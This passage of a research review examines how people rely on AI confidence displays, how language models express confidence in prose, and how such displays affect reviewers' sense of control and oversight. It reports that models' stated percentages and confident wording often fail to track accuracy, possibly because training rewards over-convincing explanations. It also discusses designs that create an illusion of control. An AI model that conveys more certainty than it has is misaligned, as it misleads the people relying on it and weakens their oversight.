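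Much of this improvement may be unrelated to reliance. The training gave people 20 additional cases with the correct answers, so they may have become better at predicting incomes. Their first answers were 78% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI, and their final answers were not significantly better than their first ones. The under-reliance measure counts wrong final answers, so it falls automatically when people make fewer mistakes of their own. A stricter measure counts only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, and on that measure the trained group was not significantly better. A control group that practised with correct answers but was shown nothing about its own confidence would show how much the calibration contributed.

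Going with the more confident side also led to some mistakes. When the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, trained people made more errors than untrained people. The comparison rule will sometimes mislead people because even a well-calibrated system is sometimes confidently wrong. Across many cases the rule should still reduce errors, provided the AI's and the person's confidence scores are both sound. But a reviewer who always follows it will accept most of the insurer's 40 errors marked 95%, because she will seldom be more than 95% sure of her own answer.

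A system could also make the comparison for the reviewer. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier project that estimated how likely the user was to be right on each case, compared this with the AI's chances and adapted the screen accordingly. The method was less effective because some users doubted the estimates of their ability. Ma and colleagues also raise the ethical concern that steering people towards one answer may reduce their autonomy. The reviewer would find her own record on different kinds of claim easier to accept because she could check it herself, but the office can compile that record only if it finds out which of her decisions were right.

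## What changes when a language model states its confidence in words?

Most of the displays discussed so far put a number, label or colour beside the advice. A language model can also express confidence in the same prose as the advice, so the user has to infer it from the wording. One answer may contain several signals of confidence, and they may be inconsistent.

### Three signals in one answer

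Suppose the insurance reviewer asks a language model whether to pay or refuse a claim for water damage, and it recommends payment. One signal of its confidence is the probability it assigned to that answer. The model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave "Pay" 54%, "Refuse" 36% and all other tokens 10%, then counting only the two decisions, its confidence in payment is 54 divided by 90, or 60%.

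If the reviewer asks the model how sure it is, it gives a percentage, perhaps 90%. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing ensures that it matches the 60%. The tone of the answer is a third signal. If the model writes "The policy clearly covers this damage", the reviewer may think the model is almost certain, although the sentence contains no estimate.

She will often have only the tone to judge by, because chatbots rarely display token probabilities and she may not think to ask for a percentage. The office could check how well calibrated any of these signals is, even tone. For example, it could count how often past answers containing the word "clearly" were correct.

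Token probabilities are also harder to use when the model can phrase one decision in many ways. "Pay", "Approve it" and "The claim is valid" all recommend payment, but the probability is split among them. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the confidence score.

### How good are the stated percentages?

Recent tests give little reason to trust the confidence percentage a model states. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players worked with 16 AI agents in tournaments. Different developers had built the agents on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On some questions, each team first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two agents, with confidence scores and explanations. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine,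 one agent wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

When the players and the agents disagreed, choosing an answer by the agents' confidence was barely better than chance. This doesn't prove that each agent was badly calibrated. If one agent gives 93% to nearly everything and another rarely goes above 87%, their scores are not comparable, even if each is informative on its own. The question writers also targeted known AI weaknesses, so the scores may be more useful on ordinary questions.

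GPT-5-mini's confidence was similarly unhelpful in the study by Xu and colleagues, where it hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

A model can also give a bad estimate consistently. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted whether learners would get individual steps of a problem right. Its probabilities were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 points when it had more context. They barely distinguished the steps learners got right from those they got wrong (correlations of 0.03 and 0.10). But repeated runs gave similar predictions, with correlations of about 0.77. These predictions were about other people's answers, so they don't measure GPT-4.1's confidence in its own. Still, they suggest that a reviewer who asks a model twice and gets 90% both times has learned little about whether 90% is right.

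Calibration probably varies a lot between models. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes work by Qazi and colleagues on fact-checking in several languages. Smaller models were less accurate but expressed more confidence, while larger ones tended to hedge more appropriately. Newer systems have overtaken all the models named here, so these results don't show how far to trust the confidence percentages given by the strongest models of late 2026. An office would need to test the model it uses on the office's own claims and repeat the test after each update.

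### What people infer from the prose

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of its internal confidence a model conveys to users. The experiments had 301 participants and used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants read the model's answer and explanation, but not the probability it gave that answer, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

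People shown the models' ordinary explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The table compares people's AUROC with that of the models' own probabilities.

| Model | Model's probability | People reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' prose didn't convey the information they had about their likely errors. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at spotting the errors.

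People also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the model's confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, so they included far more hard questions than a random sample would. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions and PaLM2 on 50%. A participant who expected the model to perform as well as it usually does would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The selection may also have raised the models' AUROC, because right and wrong answers are easier to separate when the questions differ greatly in difficulty. It doesn't explain the participants' low scores, because they saw the same questions.

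The researchers offer two explanations for the overconfident prose. Developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer detailed answers, so training may reward explanations that are too convincing. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, it may generate the text most likely to follow, which is a defence of that answer. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

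### Length and wording

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the model's explanations. They used three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") and three lengths (a long explanation, a short one and a bare statement with no reasons). For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer without helping them judge it. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference. Both values are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the reasoning. A specialist might benefit more from a 115-word explanation than from a 9-word statement, because it gives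 her more to verify.

The wording strongly affected people's confidence in the answers. They were least confident in answers marked "not sure", more confident in those marked "somewhat sure", and most confident in those marked "sure". However, telling a model to sound unsure can change its reasons as well as its tone. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity, but when told to be unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Only the bare statements, which gave no reasons, therefore show the effect of the wording alone.

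### Matching the words to the probability

Steyvers and colleagues filtered the results to estimate what would happen if the wording reflected the model's probability. They used two thresholds to match low probabilities with "not sure", middling ones with "somewhat sure" and high ones with "sure", then kept only the judgements where the participant had happened to see the matching phrase. For example, if the model's probability for an answer was 30%, they would keep a judgement made when the answer was marked "not sure" and drop one made when it was marked "sure".

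In the remaining data, for all three models, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than it did with the ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that a few words can pass on some of the model's information. But nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording was matched to its confidence throughout. People who did might learn to give the phrases more weight, or might stop noticing them if nearly every answer began with "I am sure".

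In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. Matching the wording to the probability helped them judge the model's answers but didn't make their own choices more accurate. They followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Like reviewer A, they could tell that an answer was doubtful but usually didn't have a better one. In the claims office, a doubtful answer could still be useful if it led the reviewer to pass the file to someone who knows more.

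### "I'm not sure, but..."

People respond very differently to phrases that look alike. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people in a trivia task relied on an answer, depending on the words in front of it. The table shows some of the results.

| Words before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
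| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"I would answer it's" expresses no level of confidence, yet it did as well as "fairly sure", so an answer with no hedge may come across as moderately confident. The exact figures are less certain. They are all multiples of four, which suggests there may have been only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be due to chance.

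In one large experiment, an AI's expressions of doubt made people more accurate even though they did not indicate which of its answers were wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time, and everyone could also look things up. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random.

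When the AI hedged in the first person, people were less confident in it, were less likely to agree with it and answered more accurately. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

Random hedges improved people's accuracy, most likely because a hedge prompted them to think harder or consult another source. The hedges couldn't have told them which answers were wrong. Because the AI was right half the time, rejecting more answers indiscriminately would have lost them as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones. Their accuracy rose, so they must have rejected more wrong answers than right ones.

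Random hedges would be riskier with a more accurate system. Suppose the insurer's system, which is right on 900 of 1,000 claims, hedges on a random 500 recommendations, of which about 450 are right and 50 are wrong. If the hedges made the reviewer reverse an extra 10% of these without opening the files, she would correct about 5 errors and create about 45. The hedges help only if she opens the file before deciding.

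The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so this doesn't show that the first person works better. The phrases also differ in meaning. "I'm not sure" is about the AI's knowledge, while "there is uncertainty" could mean that doctors disagree, which is no reason to distrust the AI's summary.

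Later evidence suggests that expressions of confidence have little influence in everyday use. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, most people said they checked a chatbot's answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources rather than by using the confidence it expressed. Their chatbot experiment included a version that combined sources with confident or doubtful wording, and it found only small effects overall. Medical questions made people sceptical whichever indicator they saw.

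### Reasons that people can check

The trivia players rarely mentioned confidence scores either. An experienced player watched the recordings and noted what teams cited when they revised an answer. The most common reason was agreement between the AI agents (54.8%), followed by the players' own knowledge (35.0%). Explanations accounted for 4.4% and confidence scores for 2.2%. Decisions based on confidence were right only 52.3% of the time, but this figure is imprecise because there were so few of them.

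Gor and colleagues report that confidence was a weak predictor of whether teams switched to an AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question made appropriate switching 12% more common. On one question, an agent with 95% confidence agreed with the players, and another with 80% confidence gave a different answer. The players switched to the second agent's answer, which was correct, because its explanation quoted the question.

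But the players were not always good judges of explanations. The best predictors of a correct answer were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy when used alone) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The players' choices followed surface features more closely, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%). The use of evidence was among the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices.

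This study was observational, so the effect of explanations may not be causal. An agent that knows the answer may also write a better explanation, and the players might have recognised the answer without it. Agreement did not always help teams. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer in more than 10% of cases.

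A verdict explanation justifies the model's answer, as in "Pay, because the policy covers burst pipes." An uncertainty explanation gives the reason for the model's doubt, as in "I'm unsure because the plumber's report and the photographs suggest different causes," and shows the reviewer which documents to compare. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that includes work on explaining the sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking, distinguishes whether an explanation is plausible, useful and faithful to how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. GPT-3.5, for example, produced the false doubt about the carts' direction because it was instructed to. If the plumber's report and the photographs don't conflict, an uncertainty explanation could send the reviewer to the wrong part of the file.

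### Confidence after taking the advice

Advice from generative AI can change how confident people feel even if it includes no statement about its own reliability. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and gave them a ready-made answer from GPT-4 as advice. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each plan.

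In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they asked for it on 81% of events. Those with more confidence in the AI and less in themselves were more likely to ask. Confidence in the AI grew more among people who took the advice, and self-confidence grew more among people who declined it. But the two groups differed from the start, so a second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice on two of four events or on none.

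Receiving advice raised people's confidence in the AI by 0.24 standard deviations. Average self-confidence after planning was the same with and without advice (p = 0.999), so the results don't support a general rise in self-confidence, although the paper concludes that advice raised it. Self-confidence after planning followed people's initial self-confidence less closely in the group with advice, with a slope of 0.68 compared with 0.79 in the group without (p = 0.042). With advice, someone who began one standard deviation below average would end slightly higher, at −0.68 instead of −0.79, and someone who began one standard deviation above average would end slightly lower, at 0.68 instead of 0.79. The advice seems to have drawn people towards the average, but the evidence for this is weak. On the last event, which everyone planned without advice, the groups' confidence didn't differ significantly.

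The advice had a clearer effect on what people overlooked. Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed three important steps from each piece of advice. People with advice wrote more complete plans, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for people working alone. But they included only 17.9% of the removed steps, while people working alone included 24.7%. They missed steps because the AI hadn't mentioned them, which resembles an error of omission. A confidence score for the advice wouldn't necessarily have helped, because every step in it could be right even if the plan had gaps.

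People may also misjudge the work they produce with AI. Koch cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people who solved logic problems with a language model scored about 3 points above a normative baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Koch suggests that fluent explanations make people think they understand more than they do. That is plausible, but the length experiments he cites measured people's confidence in the model's answers, not in their own understanding.

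### From numbers to prose

Experiments with confidence stated in words confirm two findings from numeric displays. People adjust how much they believe the advice from case to case when the expressed confidence varies, and judging the advice more accurately doesn't improve their decisions if they have no better answer of their own.

People learned to correct for an overconfident score, but it is less clear whether they can learn to correct for misleading prose. In Li and Steyvers's model, a person learns how much weight to give a displayed confidence c. With prose, she first has to turn "clearly" or "I'm fairly sure" into something like c, and the length of the answer may distort her estimate. When their agents disagreed, the trivia teams chose the right answer more often as the tournament went on, rising from 27.1% to 75.0% of the time. But they saw numbers, explanations and each agent's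 record together, so the improvement can't be credited to learning from any one of them.

These experiments also don't show whether a confident tone raises people's confidence in their own judgement, as displayed percentages seemed to do in the income task. The tone of the event-planning advice was the same throughout, and Steyvers and colleagues asked people only about the model's answers. To test this, researchers would need to give people the same advice in different tones and measure their confidence on later tasks done alone.

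The largest gap in the evidence concerns long answers, because the experiments on hedging used questions with a single short answer, where one phrase could cover the whole response. A language model's report on an insurance claim might describe the damage correctly, misread an exclusion in the policy and get the repair cost roughly right. The reviewer couldn't tell which of these to check from an "I'm fairly sure" at the top.

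## Do people feel more in control when a system shows its confidence?

A display that changes how much people believe the advice may also change whether they feel the decision is theirs. Suppose the insurance office adds confidence scores to its system, and the reviewer says she now feels more in charge of her claims. She may have learned which recommendations to question, or she may be approving the same ones as before with more information on the screen. To tell the difference, researchers need a good measure of how much control people feel they have and a separate record of how much they actually had.

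### Asking people and timing them

The simplest way to measure perceived control is to ask participants after each trial how much control they felt, for example on a scale from "no control" to "full control". *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that such answers may reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear. People may also judge their control by the result, and so report more control over a decision that turned out well.

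Many researchers therefore use an indirect measure, temporal binding. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, the delay tends to seem shorter than it is. Researchers usually interpret a greater underestimate of the delay as a stronger sense of agency.

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original procedure. Participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. They do this first with each event alone, then with a key press that causes the tone. Suppose a participant judges each event correctly when it occurs alone, but when her key press causes a tone 250 milliseconds (ms) later, she places the press 15 ms too late and the tone 45 ms too early. The interval then seems to last 190 ms, so the binding is 60 ms. Other experiments skip the clock and ask people to estimate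 the delay.

### Does binding measure agency?

The best evidence for binding as a measure of agency comes from a flight simulator study, *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012). Binding weakened gradually as the autopilot took over, in line with both participants' actual control and their ratings of it.

But binding also occurs without intended actions. According to *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, recent experiments have found about as much binding without them as with them, and where intention did matter, its effect was small. The brain may bind any two events that it takes to be cause and effect. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* adds predictability and attention to the possible causes. This complicates research on confidence displays, because a number on the screen could easily change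 what people attend to and so affect binding.

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, accept that the dispute is unresolved but defend careful use of binding as a measure. They recommend keeping the causal link the same across conditions and including a condition in which people only watch. They also adopt a theory that separates a basic feeling of having caused something, which binding may capture, from a considered judgement of being in control, which people give when asked. If the theory is right, binding and self-reports can disagree without either being faulty.

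*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* points out that research on agency has mostly studied control over external effects, and much less often control over one's own decisions. For example, a reviewer who presses "approve" because the software allows nothing else still causes the payment. Strong binding between the press and the payment would reflect that causal link, but it wouldn't show that she had made the decision.

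### Cues before the action and results after it

Pagliari and colleagues describe a theory in which the sense of agency builds along a chain from intention to action to effect. Part of it is retrospective, as people compare the outcome with what they expected and feel more agency if the two match. The other part is prospective and arises while they are still choosing. If the choice comes easily, they feel more in control of what follows.

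In experiments that support the prospective part, a cue that flashed too briefly for participants to notice either matched or conflicted with the key they were about to press. People felt more control when it matched, even though they didn't respond any faster. A later experiment also varied whether the key press had its expected effect, and a matching cue increased people's sense of control only when the effect was unexpected. Early cues may matter most when the outcome gives people little reason to feel in control. A reviewer seldom learns how her claims turned out, so her sense of control may depend heavily on what the screen shows before she decides.

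Good results can make people feel more in control than they are. In the dot-steering game mentioned earlier, players felt more agency when a computer discarded their mistakes. Pagliari and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which the feeling grew with performance even though participants knew that the computer was helping. The effect seems to have a limit. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian cite work by Ueda and colleagues in which the sense of agency rose with low and medium levels of automation but fell once automation passed 90%, when people could no longer credit themselves with the result, even though performance was still improving.

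A confidence display comes before the action, so on this theory it should work through the prospective part, by making the choice easier. Earlier work by Le Goff and colleagues gave some reason to expect this, since people who supervised an automated system felt more in control when it announced what it was about to do. But those messages conveyed the system's intention, not how confident it was.

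### The first test with displayed confidence

In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), Vantrepotte and colleagues directly tested the effect of showing a system's confidence. Participants steered left or right to avoid an obstacle, a moving cloud of dots. On some trials they chose the direction, and on others the system chose for them. The researchers also varied whether the system showed its confidence in each direction, and measured agency using both ratings and binding.

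When the system showed its confidence, participants had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decision, performed better and viewed the system more favourably. The 2023 follow-up used this experiment to plan its sample size, assuming moderate effects of about 0.4 standard deviations.

People also had a stronger sense of agency when the system imposed the choice, even though they had less actual control. Vantrepotte and colleagues attribute this to the lighter mental load. The opposite happened in the flight simulator.

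The role of effort is unclear, because effort and agency did not always rise together. When participants saw the system's confidence, they reported putting less effort into control but felt more agency. On harder trials, both effort and agency went up.

### Varying the system's reliability

The system in the 2022 experiment was accurate and well calibrated. To find out what happens when it isn't so accurate, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, repeated the task with systems of low, medium and high reliability. These were worse than the participants, about as good, and better. The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed 34, leaving out six whose estimates of the delay barely tracked the real one. There were 432 trials, which went as follows:

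1. A message says "You choose" or "The system chooses".
2. A cloud of dots drifts left or right for 0.8 seconds, mixed with dots that move at random.
3. The participant presses an arrow key to avoid the cloud. If the system chooses, she has to press the key it has selected. On half of the trials, the screen also shows the system's confidence in each direction.
4. A neutral sound follows, and she judges whether the delay was 250, 750 or 1,250 ms.
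5. She rates how likely the choice was to be right. If the system chose, she also rates how far she agrees with it. Then she learns whether the choice was correct.

The researchers did not ask participants how much control they felt, because they thought the answers might influence later ratings of the system. Binding is therefore the experiment's only measure of agency.

The table shows how many milliseconds people underestimated the delay by, so higher numbers mean stronger binding. The paper gives the figures for the least and most reliable systems with confidence shown. The other figures are calculated from its overall averages, assuming every condition counts equally.

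| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown | 184 | 146 | 121 |
| Confidence hidden | 134 | 147 | 134 |

The system's reliability significantly affected binding only when people could see its confidence, and binding was then strongest with the least reliable system. Showing the confidence strengthened binding by about 50 ms with that system, made no difference with the medium one, and seems to have weakened it slightly with the most reliable one. Picking the next shorter answer on one extra trial in ten would produce a 50 ms difference.

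According to the paper's abstract, users' sense of agency increased when the system showed its confidence. But the increase averages only about 12 ms across all three systems, and the results section lists no significant overall effect of showing confidence. The better the system, the less showing its confidence increased users' sense of agency, at least as measured by binding.

### More control or more effort?

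Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted that binding would be stronger with the least reliable system. They argue that people have to work harder to keep control of the task when the system is poor, and that displayed confidence helps them see when extra work is needed.

That would help the insurance office, since the reviewer would concentrate harder when the system was performing poorly. But the experiment didn't measure effort directly, and the evidence that effort strengthens binding is mixed. Le, Burke and Bayliss cite work by Howard and colleagues in which a heavier mental load weakened binding. The presumed effort also didn't lead to detectably better choices. On trials where participants chose for themselves, the confidence display significantly improved accuracy only with the most reliable system, which also produced the weakest binding.

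Participants thought better of the more reliable systems. Average usefulness ratings were 45, 55 and 67 for the low-, medium- and high-reliability systems, and showing confidence raised the overall average from 54 to 59. The display made people more satisfied only with the least reliable system. They may have reasonably valued being shown how uncertain its advice was, or the display may have made them more willing to tolerate bad advice.

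These ratings are hard to reconcile with Pagliari and colleagues' proposal that explanations make a system more acceptable by strengthening the user's sense of agency. As reliability rose in this experiment, acceptability rose but binding fell. Vantrepotte and colleagues respond that the two measures capture different things, with binding reflecting how much effort people think the task needs and acceptability coming closer to their experience of control. This interpretation saves the theory but leaves the experiment with no measure of felt control except how much people liked the system.

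### Showing confidence or giving advice?

The second comparison in the 2023 results is based on who made the choice. The table again shows the underestimate in milliseconds. The bottom row comes from the paper, and the top row is calculated from the paper's averages.

| | Participant chose | System chose |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown | 153 | 147 |
| Confidence hidden | 121 | 156 |

With confidence hidden, binding was significantly weaker when participants had complete control and chose without a machine than when the system chose for them. They were also more confident in their own choices than in the system's. Vantrepotte and colleagues acknowledge the apparent contradiction and answer that confidence estimates whether a decision is right, whereas agency concerns who caused the outcome. But participants caused the sound by pressing a key in every condition, so it remains puzzling that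 binding was weakest when they had also made the choice.

The left-hand column doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the display gave a score for each direction and so also showed which one the system favoured. Without the display, participants who chose for themselves had no advice. The increase from 121 to 153 ms therefore comes from comparing advice that includes confidence with no advice.

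The right-hand column is a cleaner test because the system's choice was visible whether or not a confidence score was shown. Here binding was, if anything, slightly weaker with the confidence score (147 ms) than without it (156 ms).

The reviewer sees a recommendation on every claim and can reject any of them, so neither column matches her situation. To test whether confidence scores would make her feel more in control, researchers would have to show everyone the recommendation, let everyone reject it, and vary only the score. The 2022 and 2023 experiments didn't include that comparison.

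### The case for a useful illusion

When the system chose, participants had no way to change its choice, however low its displayed confidence. Even if a display makes people feel more in control in that situation, it doesn't increase their effective control. The feeling might still be worth having if it changes how they behave.

Pagliari and colleagues suggest that even an illusion of control may keep operators engaged, and so reduce the out-of-the-loop problem described earlier. They cite studies that linked a reduced sense of agency to weaker error monitoring in the brain. Other studies found that people pay more attention to events they control and remember them better. Drivers who used cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency than drivers who controlled their own speed.

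Most of this evidence is about people whose actual control differed. A driver using cruise control no longer works the accelerator, so she may brake slowly because she has less control, rather than because she feels less in control. To show that an illusion of control helps, an experiment would have to strengthen the feeling without changing people's actual control, then test how well they respond to a failure. In another study that Pagliari and colleagues describe, drivers of an automated car obeyed reminders to hold the wheel and watch the road but still failed to stop it from hitting an obstacle, which suggests that looking engaged isn't enough.

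They also acknowledge that creating illusions of control raises "obvious ethical questions", which designers must weigh against the benefits. They warn that explanation can become manipulation, and that its purpose shouldn't be to get operators to accept a system's proposals without discussion.

An illusion of control also removes a reason to complain, a drawback they don't discuss. For someone with a duty to oversee a system, this illusion seems worse than correctly feeling powerless. The reviewer whose reversals went into a log that nobody read would have been better off feeling powerless, because she might then have asked where her reversals were going.

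### Explanations can work in either direction

Only the two experiments by Vantrepotte and colleagues varied displayed confidence. Other recent studies varied explanations, how help arrived or the presence of an artificial partner, so they apply to confidence displays only by analogy.

Detailed reasons may weaken people's sense that a decision is their own. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 students, mostly in business, ten management scenarios, each with an AI's recommendation on a decision such as whom to hire. Half of the students saw six to eight reasons with each recommendation, while the others saw only a brief statement. After each scenario, students rated seven statements about autonomy, for example that the decision would be theirs.

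Those who saw the detailed reasons gave an average rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the others. This difference is small (0.19 standard deviations), about what would result if one student in nine had marked every statement one point lower. Their ratings were lower in all six scenarios for which the researchers report tests, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. At the end of the study, when students rated their autonomy in working with AI generally, the two groups' ratings were almost identical (3.38 and 3.37).

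Margondai and colleagues suggest that a long list of reasons makes the AI look like the expert and leaves the person to approve its conclusion. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The scenarios were also imaginary, so students rated how they would feel about a decision that had no consequences for them.

The researchers recommend adapting explanations to personality because students who scored high on openness to experience felt more autonomy when given detailed reasons. But the difference was only 0.06 points among 182 people, which could easily be due to chance.

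In *Aligning Minds and Machines*, a preprint on simulated autonomous driving, people felt less in control when the AI took over more of the driving, and explanations partly restored their sense of control. The most effective explanations combined the reason for the immediate manoeuvre with the longer-term goal. Explanations worked less well when people had stated an intention and the car did something else.

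The two results may be compatible. In the car, the AI has already taken over, and an explanation at least helps the passenger anticipate what comes next. In the management scenarios, the student still made the decision, and a page of the AI's reasons may have left her less room to reason for herself. A reviewer's position is closer to the student's. But a confidence score may not affect a reviewer in the same way, because a score such as "70%" gives no reasons, and a low score might even encourage her to take the decision back.

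People can also give up some direct control without feeling less in control. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared two ways of getting an AI's help with problems: a button that users pressed when they wanted help, and a timer that delivered it automatically according to their settings. People with the timer had less control over when help appeared, but didn't report a loss of agency. Their sense of agency may have been accurate, since they had chosen the timer's settings in advance.

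### When the two measures disagree

Le, Burke and Bayliss measured agency in both ways and got opposite results. Their participants watched a circle grow and had to stop it before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. They worked alone in one condition, and in another they had a partner called Bobby, a computer program that could also stop the circle. Bobby gave no advice and displayed no confidence level. The results below cover only trials in which the participant stopped the circle.

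| | Experiment 1 (123 people) | Experiment 2 (102 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated control out of 100, alone | 69 | 72 |
| Rated control out of 100, with Bobby | 63 | 62 |
| Estimated delay ÷ actual delay, alone | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Estimated delay ÷ actual delay, with Bobby | 0.91 | 0.84 |

People said they had less control with Bobby, yet the delay between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour seemed shorter to them. This effect, called binding, is supposed to indicate more agency. The researchers suggest that people reported less control because they feel less responsible when someone else could have acted. Binding may have increased because participants could now leave the job to Bobby, which made acting more of a choice.

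The evidence is stronger for the effect on ratings of control than for the effect on binding. Across both experiments, the ratings were more than 1,000 times as likely if Bobby had an effect as if he didn't, while the binding results were only three times as likely. The second experiment added a condition in which Bobby only watched. Ratings of control in that condition were about the same as when people worked alone, so the drop in ratings depended on whether he could act. Binding in that condition fell between its levels in the other two conditions and didn't differ significantly from either.

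This matters for the 2023 confidence experiment, which measured control only through binding. If a machine that can act increases binding but lowers reported control, participants whose choices the system imposed may have felt less in control than their binding suggests. Asking them would have helped to settle this, although people's answers are also imperfect. When participants in the first circle experiment only watched the circle stop by itself, they still rated their control over it at 32 out of 100.

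## Does displayed confidence make human oversight more effective?

A reviewer's sense of control doesn't show how well she oversees the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, considers oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer (EDPS, 2025). For someone reviewing AI advice, that mostly means catching errors.

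### Suspicion and skill

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to human oversight, treating errors as the signal. Sensitivity here is how well a reviewer detects errors, and response bias is how readily she reports one, given the evidence she perceives. In the earlier formula for d′, the wrong recommendations she reverses now count as hits, and the correct ones she reverses count as false alarms.

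The table uses invented figures for the insurer's 1,000 claims, of which the system gets 100 wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct advice reversed (of 900) | d′ | Claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 18 | 2.05 | 932 |
| More suspicious | 70 | 57 | 2.05 | 913 |
| More sensitive | 70 | 18 | 2.58 | 952 |

If a confidence display only makes the reviewer more suspicious, she catches 20 more errors, for a total of 70, but also reverses 39 more correct recommendations, so the office gets 19 fewer claims right. This could still be worthwhile if missing an error is more than about twice as harmful as reversing a correct recommendation. If the display instead improves her sensitivity, she catches the same 70 errors without reversing any more correct recommendations. An office that counts only the errors she catches can't distinguish between these two effects.

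Changing a label can be enough to alter how people correct errors. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* describes an experiment in which education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if it was attributed to an AI than if it was attributed to a person. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The experiment can't separate sensitivity from response bias because the experts didn't also review correct scores.

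Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, and point out that detecting them requires a standard of fairness. Confidence scores are usually calculated without one. If the insurer's past decisions underpaid claims from one district, a system that learned from them could recommend the same low payments with 95% confidence. The score would be well calibrated against the old decisions, and it would discourage the reviewer from looking for the unfairness.

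### How confidence changes the evidence a reviewer needs

A reviewer should need stronger evidence to reverse a recommendation marked 95% than one marked 70%. Suppose the displayed confidence is calibrated and wrongly reversing a recommendation is as bad as wrongly accepting one. At 95%, the odds that the advice is right are 19 to 1, so the reviewer should reverse it only if what she finds in the file is more than 19 times as likely to appear when the advice is wrong as when it is right. At 70%, it need only be more than about 2.3 times as likely (70/30). If undated invoices are three times as common when the advice is wrong, finding one would justify reversing a recommendation marked 70% but not one marked 95%.

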